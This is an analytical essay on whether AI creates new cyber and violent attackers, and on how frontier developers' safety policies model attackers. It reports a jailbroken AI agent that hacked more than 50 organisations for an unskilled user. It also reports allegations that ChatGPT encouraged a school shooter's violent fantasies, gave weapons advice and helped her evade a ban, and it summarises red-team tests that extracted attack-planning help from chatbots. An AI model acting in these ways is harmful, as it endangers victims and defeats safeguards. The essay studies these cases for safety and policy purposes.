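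The strongest evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skill comes from an attacker the security company SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t*, this French speaker typed 1,801 instructions to an AI agent over nine days in November 2026. The agent attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. It stole an insurer's customer database and files from 13 town halls, although the attacker had trouble even finding the files the agent produced.

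Hughes and colleagues had found that unskilled people got little out of AI, and Talos had found that novices had limited success. BabidiGhost did much better. This may be because agents had improved since the forum study's main sample ended in December 2025, or BabidiGhost may have been an exception. One case can show that an unskilled person can now do this, but not how many are doing it.

It doesn't show that AI drew BabidiGhost into crime either. They could have spent years downloading attack scripts with little success before finding a tool that worked. Only a record of what they did before November would settle this.

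The targets may be a better sign of change. Small-town archives seem an odd choice for someone with limited time, unless that person has an agent that can attack 50 organisations in nine days. But we can't tell whether the mix of targets has shifted, because we have no comparable record of what unskilled attackers were doing a year earlier.

Published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Malbear and SOCRadar both made their discoveries because the attacker had left files open to the internet, which careful attackers don't do. Published cases also come mostly from security companies, which have little reason to publicise an attack in which AI made no difference.

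### AI in 84% of ransomware attacks

A single striking case can't show how common AI has become among criminals, but a survey seems like it could. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, which is based on a survey, received a lot of attention in October 2026 under headlines such as CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Semperis sells products that protect companies' login systems and help them recover from attacks.

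The 84% combines two kinds of attack. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) says that 40% of respondents reported an AI-based attack, while 44% reported that attackers had manipulated the victim's own AI systems. An attacker could do the second without using any AI, for instance by typing misleading instructions into a company's chatbot, so only the 40% is about criminals using AI.

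The two figures add up to exactly 84%, but this total double-counts any respondents who reported both kinds of attack. The survey may have allowed only one answer, though many companies could have experienced both.

The headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. CBS's opening sentence correctly refers to 84% of surveyed victims, but Semperis's own website makes the same mistake as the headline. The difference is large because 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once in the past year. Suppose 100 companies each suffered three attacks, and 84 of the companies reported AI in just one of the three. Then 84% of victims would have faced an attack involving AI, but only 28% of attacks (84 of 300) would have involved it.

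The survey also covered only organisations where ransomware had disrupted business. The polling company Censuswide questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals at such organisations in nine countries in the first half of 2026. If AI makes attacks more disruptive, its use would be more common in this sample than in ransomware attacks in general.

Victims may not know whether an attacker used AI. Bitdefender's specialists had the exact commands and timings from the attack on the schools and still could not be certain. A typical IT manager has less evidence and may have heard in the news that AI is behind most attacks.

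Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) found that 65% of ransomware victims believed AI had made the attack more effective, which is hard to reconcile with the other survey's 40%. Proofpoint also sells security products. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so neither disproves the other, but the gap of 25 percentage points suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording and the sample. The surveys show that many victims think AI was used against them, but neither measures how many attacks would have failed, or gone to a different target, without it.

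Semperis's survey may contain better evidence of changing targets, though that evidence has no clear connection with AI. THE Journal reports that attackers threatened the families or friends of staff in 37% of cases. Semperis also found that the share of victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% and then 59%. Attackers may be pressuring new people because the old threats work less well. However, Semperis changed how it chose its sample this year, so the latest fall may not be real.

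### Will 2027 be different?

Lyne and MacColl expect criminals to keep experimenting with AI agents but think that few will rely on them unless existing methods become much less profitable. Their main reason is that so many organisations have poor security that ransomware groups have an effectively unlimited supply of victims. A group that already has more victims than it can handle gains little from a tool that breaks into more. In the six-stage model, AI is removing a barrier that was no longer limiting these groups.

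*AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports on a talk given in Dublin in November 2026 by Bob McArdle, who leads cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI. McArdle said that ransomware groups have so far used AI mainly for speed and efficiency. Some use it to find the most important data on a victim's network, and some have chatbots handle the early stages of negotiation. He expects 2027 to be a turning point.

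He predicts three larger changes. The first is that access to companies' networks will become much cheaper, because AI tools can quickly find and exploit weaknesses. The specialists who now sell such access would have to offer something harder to get, such as control over the most protected parts of a network. Cheaper access would also make it easier to start a ransomware group, so he expects more small groups to form and large ones to take over some of them.

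Second, he predicts that the sale of stolen data will grow alongside extortion. Stolen files are usually a mess, but AI can sort them into the organised data buyers want, such as a list of customers with their bank details. Third, he expects new forms of extortion. As companies gather their data in one place for AI systems to use, attackers could threaten to tamper with those systems.

The first prediction and Lyne and MacColl's argument could both be right. If access was never what limited the gangs, it could become very cheap without much effect on who gets attacked. The negotiating chatbots are a greater challenge to their argument. If a group can't handle more victims because it has too few people to deal with them, software that negotiates would remove that limit.

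The disagreement also depends on whether current methods are still profitable. Sophos found that the median ransom demand and the median payment both fell in 2026. THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026) reports the third-quarter rise in ransomware activity using figures from the security company NCC Group. Attackers may be working harder for less money per victim, and Lyne and MacColl would expect them to try something new in that situation. But total revenue seems to have held up in 2025, and a few victims still pay enormous sums.

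AI could even delay the change. If it halves the cost of an ordinary ransomware attack, a gang can carry on as before even when a smaller share of victims pay, because it avoids the losses that might have forced it to innovate.

The market in stolen data would change whom criminals attack more than anything else McArdle predicts. An extortionist needs a victim who will pay, so an organisation can make itself a less attractive target by refusing. Someone who sells the data to other criminals doesn't need the victim to pay, so a charity or town hall that would never pay a ransom could still be worth attacking for its records. If McArdle is right, such organisations, including those publicly committed to never paying, should make up a growing share of victims in 2027.

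## Whether AI help creates new violent attackers

Even a few new attackers would matter a great deal if they committed shootings or bombings. Since January 2025, police, courts and researchers have linked chatbots to a growing number of violent plots, most of them by individuals or small cells. It is hard to tell whether these people would have attacked without a chatbot, and the same problem arises with low-skilled hackers who suddenly do well with AI.

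A chatbot could have played any of four parts in such a plot.

| What the chatbot did | What the records should show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone already committed | A decision to attack before the first questions to the chatbot | A more capable attacker |
| Turned a vague wish into a plan | Long-standing violent thoughts, but no practical steps until the chatbot helped | A new attacker |
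| Raised the ambition of a plan | An existing plan that became more harmful after the conversations | A worse attack |
| Made no difference | A plan the chatbot did not change, using help that was easy to get elsewhere | None |

Someone who has fantasised about violence for years still counts as a new attacker if a chatbot's help leads them to act.

The order of events is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Someone who decides to attack may ask a chatbot about it the same evening and start preparing the next day. The preparations then follow the conversation, even though the decision caused both.

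### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven bystanders suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025), he did this on 27 December, the day before he rented the truck.

His notes give reasons for the attack that have nothing to do with a chatbot. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) reports that he wanted to give the country a "wake up call" and was troubled by the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. He had no criminal history. The published notes do not show whether he decided to act before or after he started asking ChatGPT questions.

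ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reports that he had considered the Grand Canyon before he chose the hotel, and that police did not know why he switched. He wrote that he did not intend to kill anyone but himself, yet the truck contained material that could have made the explosion much worse. Investigators could not tell whether he had chosen not to detonate this material or it had failed to go off. Because his intentions are so unclear, nobody can say whether ChatGPT made him more ambitious.

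The sheriff called the use of ChatGPT a "game changer", while experts quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about how worrying it was. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the chatbot had provided only information already public, along with warnings against illegal activity. If so, a search engine would probably have helped the attacker almost as much. Most likely, ChatGPT either helped a man who already meant to do something drastic or made no difference.

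### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and young half-brother and then attacked a secondary school. In all, she killed eight people and wounded 27 before killing herself.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its misuse-detection systems flagged it. The company did not tell the police at the time. It told The Standard that her use of ChatGPT had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others".

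Much more came out in December 2026, when survivors, victims' relatives and the British Columbia government filed an amended complaint against OpenAI that quotes her conversations. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, gave her advice on weapons, encouraged her and, after the ban, helped her avoid detection on a second account. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that she revealed violent thoughts in one conversation in spring 2025.

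Of the known cases, this one looks most like a chatbot turning a violent wish into a plan. She talked about violence long before she acted, and ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her for months. Some of its alleged advice was about how to kill more people, so it may also have led her to plan a deadlier attack.

But she could have had the same conversations if she had been determined to attack from the start. Chat logs can't show what she wanted before she first raised the subject. Other records might, and Canadian police said after the attack that they were reviewing her devices, social media and online activity, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

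A person may also have encouraged the attacker. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying that she chatted with the attacker for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. If a court finds this is true, it will be very hard to separate the woman's influence from the chatbot's. The complaint against OpenAI is also one side's account, and the lawyers who wrote it had a strong incentive to quote the most damaging passages.

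### Plots with a group behind them

In two Indian cases, the plotters had links to established terrorist organisations, which makes it less likely that a chatbot gave them the idea. The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research explosives before a deadly blast in Delhi in November 2025 (reported in McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*).

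That same month, police in Gujarat disrupted a plot to poison large numbers of people with ricin. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes the main suspect as a doctor who allegedly took direction from a handler in the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. The suspect had consulted search engines and a chatbot, but investigators concluded that he had failed to isolate the toxin. The handler is a more obvious source of his intent than the chatbot.

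AI doesn't always help committed fighters either. A faction of Boko Haram used it to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could cross trenches. The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

In other cases, too little information is public to judge. Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack for ideological reasons, and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning. They have released few details, so it is unclear whether the teenager held the ideology before using the chatbot.

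*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, describes the Montreal arrest. The ICCT had identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI between the start of 2025 and October 2026. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) also found a notable rise in AI use, based on their own database. The plotters they recorded used AI to learn, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics.

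A rise like this would happen even if AI had no effect on violence. Suppose 100 people plot attacks each year, and the share who use a chatbot for everyday questions grows from 10% to 50%. If those users also ask it about their plots, the number of AI-linked plots rises from 10 to 50 a year, while the number of plotters stays at 100.

The total number of attacks is therefore more informative than the number that involved AI. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual report on terrorism, lists 45 attacks in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. The total for 2024 was 58, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Over the same period, arrests for terrorism-related offences rose from 449 to 486. If chatbots were creating many new terrorists in Europe, the number of attacks should have risen. However, police may have arrested some people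 before their ideas became plots, and a handful of extra attackers would not be noticeable in totals that vary this much. The figures also exclude killings with no political motive, including many school shootings.

### How much difficulty holds people back

Whether AI creates new attackers depends partly on why most people with violent ideas never act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, an article on the website of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Klempner (2026) argues that mainly a lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks, because wanting to cause mass harm takes no special knowledge. In Klempner's view, AI narrows the gap between wanting to attack and being able to by helping people past the failures that used to make them give up.

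Klempner gives a rule for how quickly they give up. Each time the effort that a plot requires doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. In other words, the number who carry on is inversely proportional to the effort:

number who carry on = constant ÷ effort

Suppose 8 out of 1,000 people with a violent idea would carry out a certain kind of plot, and a tool that halves the effort raises that number to 16. The additional eight would be new attackers, even though nobody wants violence more than before.

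Difficulty does make some offenders quit, as the burglars who gave up after a setback show. But testing the exact rule would require counting people who dropped their plots before anyone noticed them. The rule also matters less for simple attacks. According to ASIS International, most of the EU's terrorist plots in 2025 involved people acting alone or in small cells and using simple methods. Someone who plans to use a knife or a car has little to learn from a chatbot, so better information can't save them much effort. Obtaining a gun or finding the nerve to use it may be harder, but Klempner's argument is mostly about knowledge.

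Klempner also suggests that a chatbot can act as a partner and mentor to people who have neither. In a study of lone attackers and plotters between 1990 and 2012, just over half were socially isolated. A chatbot's encouragement could matter for simple attacks too, because it may give people some of the nerve they lack. The allegations about Tumbler Ridge fit this idea better than they fit the argument about knowledge, although the attacker apparently also had a human confidant.

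There is good evidence that chatbots can give harmful help. In February 2026, testers at Alice, the AI safety company where Klempner works, got dangerous information from leading models through ordinary conversation. DW reports that Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 terrorism-related requests to 27 models and got usable information in 32% of cases. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that US government investigators posing as ordinary users also got four popular chatbots to help plan conventional attacks. But none of the testers wanted to hurt anybody, so their results can't show how often such help leads someone to attack.

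Alexe, also writing for GNET, argues instead that AI changes how intent forms and makes early preparation easier to hide. She accepts that AI does not remove the physical obstacles to chemical and biological weapons, and notes that more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s have caused no mass casualties. Her point about hiding is plausible, since a private conversation attracts less attention than a visit to a laboratory. Her evidence about intent is weaker, because in her main example, the Gujarat plot, the doctor allegedly had a handler directing him.

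Sceptics reply that people become terrorists through a slow, largely social process that technology may aid but rarely causes. They also expect terrorists to use AI mostly to do familiar things faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, described terrorists' adoption of AI as relatively slow, though that was before the Delhi and Tumbler Ridge attacks.

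The sceptics are persuasive about propaganda, which most people ignore. Their argument applies less well to a chatbot that answers one troubled person for a year, because this resembles a relationship more than it does propaganda, and the sceptics believe relationships are what draw people into violence.

In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the debate concentrates on the wrong weapons. He thinks terrorists are more likely to use AI to improve attacks with guns and bombs, which already kill thousands of people a year. Many such attacks fail because the attackers are incompetent or badly organised, and AI could help with both problems. He compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168,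 and attributes much of the difference to knowledge and planning.

The attacks in Las Vegas, Tumbler Ridge and Delhi support Brobst's point about the choice of weapon, since all three involved guns or explosives, while the Gujarat ricin plot never led to an attack. His comparison is less convincing. The Boston bombers had the internet, but the Oklahoma City bombers, who killed far more people, learned largely from military training and printed books. Practical experience may have mattered more than access to information. A chatbot that can answer follow-up questions might replace some of that experience, but we can't tell from the Oklahoma City bombing how much.

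His argument is also mainly about existing attackers. If he is right, AI could cause many more deaths without creating new attackers.

### The people who never appear in the records

All the known cases came to light because somebody carried out an attack or the police caught them first. People who gave up after a chatbot refused to help them are almost never identified, and neither are people who got the help they asked for and then lost interest.

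In a hypothetical year, 1,000 people raise a violent idea with a chatbot. It refuses to help 900 of them, and they all drop the idea. It helps the other 100, and ten of them attack. Police find incriminating chat logs from all ten, and newspapers report ten AI-assisted attacks.

The police files would look the same whether AI had increased or reduced the number of attackers. If only five of the 1,000 would have attacked without chatbots, AI has doubled the number. If 20 would have, AI has halved it, perhaps because some people took a refusal as a reason to stop or followed the chatbot's advice to seek help.

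Developers see more than the police do, but they also miss a lot. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the police named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In Las Vegas, the sheriff did not think the soldier's questions could have raised any flags. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation.

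How attacks are investigated and reported also affects the count. Investigators now routinely look for chatbot logs, and an attack that involved ChatGPT makes a better headline than one that involved a search engine. Chatbots may therefore appear more important than other sources the same attackers used.

### Records that would help

Developers could publish how many accounts they ban for planning violence, how many they report to the police and what the police find. It would be even more useful to know whether people who are refused stop, rephrase the request, open another account or move to a rival's model. Companies tighten their safeguards on known dates, so researchers could compare users' behaviour before and after, much as economists did with airport screening. They would need data from several companies, because a single company can't tell whether a user has given up or switched to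 a competitor.

Such data may soon become easier to collect. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. More referrals would identify some people who are missing from today's records. But when the police step in early, nobody learns whether the person would have carried out an attack.

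Courts can provide the full history of one person, which company statistics lack. OpenAI failed to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's logs secret, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports. Complete logs, including any refusals, would be more informative than the passages that lawyers select. Researchers could compare the dates in them with the person's diaries, messages, searches and purchases to see whether the first practical step came before or after the chatbot's help.

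They would need the same kind of timeline for attackers who never used a chatbot. If people who use chatbots move from first thought to first purchase much faster than similar people who don't, or abandon their plans less often, that would be evidence that AI leads people with violent wishes to make plans.

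## What AI developers assume about attackers

AI developers have to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone has used it, so they imagine its attackers instead of waiting for records like these.

Many large developers set out their assumptions about attackers in a frontier safety policy, a public document that explains how the company will test its models for severe dangers and respond to any it finds. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve developers had published such a policy by April 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares how all twelve describe attackers.

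In these policies, a company promises to apply safeguards it described beforehand if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic's original policy also committed the company to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones.

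### From a harm to a safeguard

Developers base their reasoning about safeguards on a threat model, a structured account of who might attack, what they want, how they would attack and what harm would follow. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic prioritizes biological attacks that could start a pandemic. It cites the harm from Covid-19, including an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, to show how great the damage could be. It ranks chemical weapons lower because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do as much harm, which would give the authorities time to respond.

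Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon would take months, and that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) that work on any question in the field without making the answers worse, because one of these could guide someone through the whole project. A jailbreak that soon stops working would be of little use. Anthropic concedes that a non-expert might instead get a complete plan in a single session, and it is less confident in its safeguards against that.

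The next step is to test whether the model helps. Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but no Claude model, and another had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, but every participant made critical errors.

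Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70%. Claude Opus 4 scored lower, but the threshold was within the score's margin of error of 13 percentage points. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards and applied them. These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers.

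### The attackers three companies describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of a known kind. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model crosses it if "a well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred top specialists.

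Anthropic has changed its description of this second attacker more than once. A version of the policy from March 2025 referred to state programmes with moderate resources, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). By April 2026 the example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the company revised the threshold again in May. Each change may have been an improvement, but a model that passed an assessment based on one description would not necessarily pass under a different one.

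The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in force in April 2026 refers to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" and "an expert" for chemical and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, it refers to "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the people who might seek such weapons as "low to medium resourced actors". This includes people with little money and no scientific training, whom OpenAI's description excludes because OpenAI defines its novice by training. OpenAI's description also covers a wealthy biology graduate, who has too many resources to fit Google DeepMind's.

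Google DeepMind also uses its description to judge the risk of theft. It argues that the attackers who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing the model as an organised cybercrime gang. That is plausible if the thieves are also the users. But a gang could sell a stolen model to people who could not have stolen it themselves, just as specialists routinely sell stolen access to ransomware gangs.

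### What the twelve policies leave out

Zhang extracted every passage in which the twelve developers describe attackers who might use CBRN weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He found that the developers often left their assumptions implicit, and that they used different standards when they spelled them out.

| Developer | Attacker using CBRN weapons | Attacker in cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | Someone with, for example, undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
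| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Microsoft | People with science degrees, or experts with PhDs | People with little skill, or well-resourced experts |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, or better-resourced teams | None described |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia | None described | None described |

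Among AI developers, Magic describes its hypothetical hacker in the most detail, specifying an education, a budget and a deadline. Other companies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have mostly published no descriptions of attackers, although they can't withdraw a model after release.

Test results are hard to interpret when a developer hasn't specified which attacker it is worried about. Evaluators often give a model several attempts at a task and count it as a success if any attempt works. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing some step of an attack on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% with five attempts and about 87% with 100. An impatient attacker with little money might stop after five, while a patient one might pay for 100. Without deciding which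 attacker it is worried about, a company has no good reason to choose one test over the other, even though the choice could determine whether the model passes.

Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models succeed at hacking tasks more often when testers allow them more computation. Earlier tests allowed little computation, so they underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

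### Six attributes and no motive

Zhang's remedy is a common way of describing attackers, with six attributes that evaluators would fill in before they begin testing.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing chatbot | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the field |
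| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

He based the financial tiers on what past attackers spent. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, while Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas programme cost about $69 million in 2026 money. He based the time tiers on records of how long American terrorists planned their attacks and how long hackers stayed inside networks before anyone noticed. He admits that these two periods are different phases of an attack.

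Five attributes have five tiers and infrastructure has four, which allows 12,500 profiles. Nobody could test them all, but two examples show how the appropriate test depends on the profile. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has access to a university laboratory. Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps such a person with planning, using participants who already know biology. The other is a group of five criminals who know how to use AI but know little about their targets. For them, he would test whether a model can supply the knowledge they lack over several sessions.

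Even these examples don't quite fit the tiers. Zhang puts the graduate, who has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, in the tier for people who run their own models. He puts the criminals in the tier for attackers who own their infrastructure, although they rent theirs. If Zhang finds the boundaries of his own taxonomy hard to apply, two companies may well describe the same attacker differently.

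All six attributes describe an attacker's means and endurance, and none covers motive or choice of objective. Zhang set out to classify "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries", which excluded motive from the start. Motive appears only in the descriptions of the two examples, where the graduate is "ideologically committed" and the criminals want money. Zhang places the criminals in a short time-horizon tier because they want a quick payoff, so motive evidently affects some of the attributes.

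An attacker profile that leaves out what a group wants to attempt can miss an important change. Al-Qaeda's profile would have been much the same just before and just after Zawahiri read about biological weapons in 1999, because the group had not become richer or more skilled, but it now wanted to try something new. This omission matters a great deal for deciding which tests to run. It may not matter for designing a test, because a model's answers would be equally useful to a microbiologist with any motive.

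### What an uplift trial measures

A collaboration including Scale AI and the University of Oxford published another uplift trial in March 2026. Zhang reports that novices who could use several frontier models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who could only search the internet.

Neither this trial nor Anthropic's could have detected a change of objective, because the organisers gave every participant the task. To see what is missing, it helps to separate two quantities:

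expected number of successful attacks = number of people who try × average chance of success

An uplift trial gives only indirect evidence about an attacker's chance of success. A score of 63% doesn't mean a plan has a 63% chance of working, and critical errors could make even a high-scoring plan fail. The trial provides no information about how many people would attempt an attack, since nobody in it decided to become an attacker.

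ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a record of an earlier version of the policy, shows how easily the number of people who could carry out an attack is confused with the number who would try. Anthropic justified its threshold for CBRN weapons by the increase in "the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage". A trial can provide evidence about that number, but how many would try also depends on what they want.

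Trials also set how long participants work. Someone who agrees to work for two days will probably do so, whereas someone planning an attack alone may give up on the first evening. If Klempner is right that AI keeps discouraged plotters going, a trial could miss much of AI's effect. It could also exaggerate the danger if most real attackers would rather use a gun than follow even an excellent plan for a biological weapon.

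Measuring ability alone is already hard. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers conduct uplift trials. Zhang draws on their work to explain that results depend heavily on who takes part, how much time they have and which tasks they do. People who use the results to make decisions often don't know where a trial's assumptions stop applying. In a separate study of AI and biology tests for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) stressed that tiny differences in participants' expertise or resources can have large, unexpected effects.

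A better trial could fix many of these problems and still not measure motive. Organisers could also let participants choose among several harmless stand-in tasks, to see whether a model changes what people consider worth attempting. But volunteers don't risk prison or death and have no cause to fight for, so their choices might be very different from those of attackers.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

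The size of the effect a trial finds depends on what the model is compared with. Marginal risk is the risk a new tool adds to what attackers could already do without it, but "without it" can mean several things.

Anthropic alone has used at least three baselines. Its uplift trial compared Claude with the internet. The higher weapons threshold in its July 2026 policy compares a world with the new model to one without it, such as a world with only the best AI of 2023. Its February Risk Report used "marginal" for the risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems.

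Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with only the internet, 2% with the best AI of 2023, 5% with rival companies' current models and 6% with a new model. The new model adds five, four or one percentage points, depending on the baseline. Zhang describes developers who use different assumptions about attackers as "measuring a delta against a different zero", which also describes developers who choose different baselines.

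Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide a rising danger. If ten companies in turn each release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by one point over the previous model, every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the chance has risen by ten points in total. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the model scored only 1.2 points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge, and rival open-weight models did about as well. gpt-oss-120b added little compared with those rivals, but that is not evidence that the models as a group were harmless.

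Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by also estimating absolute risk, meaning the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. In February it rated its contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" on both measures. It also acknowledged that how much AI is to blame for an attack would depend on what the attacker would otherwise have done. An uplift trial can't measure this, because participants in the internet group get the same task as the other participants and can't choose a different kind of attack, such as a bombing.

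### Where AI saves attackers money

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer for cyberattacks, with a framework that considers how much AI could reduce an attacker's costs. A cyberattack has several stages, from studying the target to acting inside its network, and AI may help with some much more than others. Zhang cites their work as an example of research that considers attackers' strategies, objectives and constraints as well as a model's capabilities.

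An impressive ability may matter little if it barely lowers the cost of an attack. For example, an attack might cost $10,000, with $500 spent on writing malicious software and $9,500 on studying the victim. A model that writes the software perfectly for free would save the attacker 5%, while a model that is mediocre at research but halves its cost would save 47.5%. The first model would look more dangerous on a programming test, but the second would make more new victims worth attacking.

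Unlike an uplift score, a cost estimate also fits into the rule for choosing between attacks. If evaluators know that a tool cuts the cost of attacking a small firm from $3,000 to $1,000, they can work out whether small firms have become worth attacking, provided they can estimate the rule's other terms. Like the rule, this approach works best when the attackers are criminals who want money.

### The case for a fixed attacker

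Developers have good reasons to keep their assumptions about attackers fixed, one of which is that fixed assumptions can be tested. A company can recruit people with undergraduate science degrees and measure what they achieve, but it can't recruit people who are about to take up terrorism. Fixed assumptions also let two companies test against the same attacker and compare whose model helps more. Zhang proposes a public registry in which companies would record their attacker profiles before they know the results, much as economists register experiments in advance. This would make it harder for companies to choose a convenient profile afterwards.

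A developer can also assume the worst, for example that somebody is already determined to start a pandemic. It then doesn't need to predict how anyone would come to want that. Anthropic reasons similarly, because it considers the possible harm great enough to justify safeguards even if few people ever try. The argument is persuasive for pandemic weapons, since Aum Shinrikyo showed that a group with money and scientists can want mass deaths.

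The worst case still has to be realistic, or every model would have to be safe in the hands of a superpower. Anthropic considers only teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", so it still has to make the judgement about attackers that assuming the worst case was meant to avoid. In its February report, Anthropic said it was uncertain about threat actors' characteristics and skills.

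Assuming the worst also protects only against harms that the developer has thought of. Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for other kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and conventional weapons. The policy's narrower scope is partly deliberate, because Anthropic reserves it for catastrophes and has separate rules against such misuse. But the company's February risk assessment also assumed that the attackers who matter would concentrate on the uses its safeguards were built to block. Those safeguards are broad, and the assumption is reasonable for an attacker set on causing a pandemic, but it is weaker for one who would accept another way to kill.

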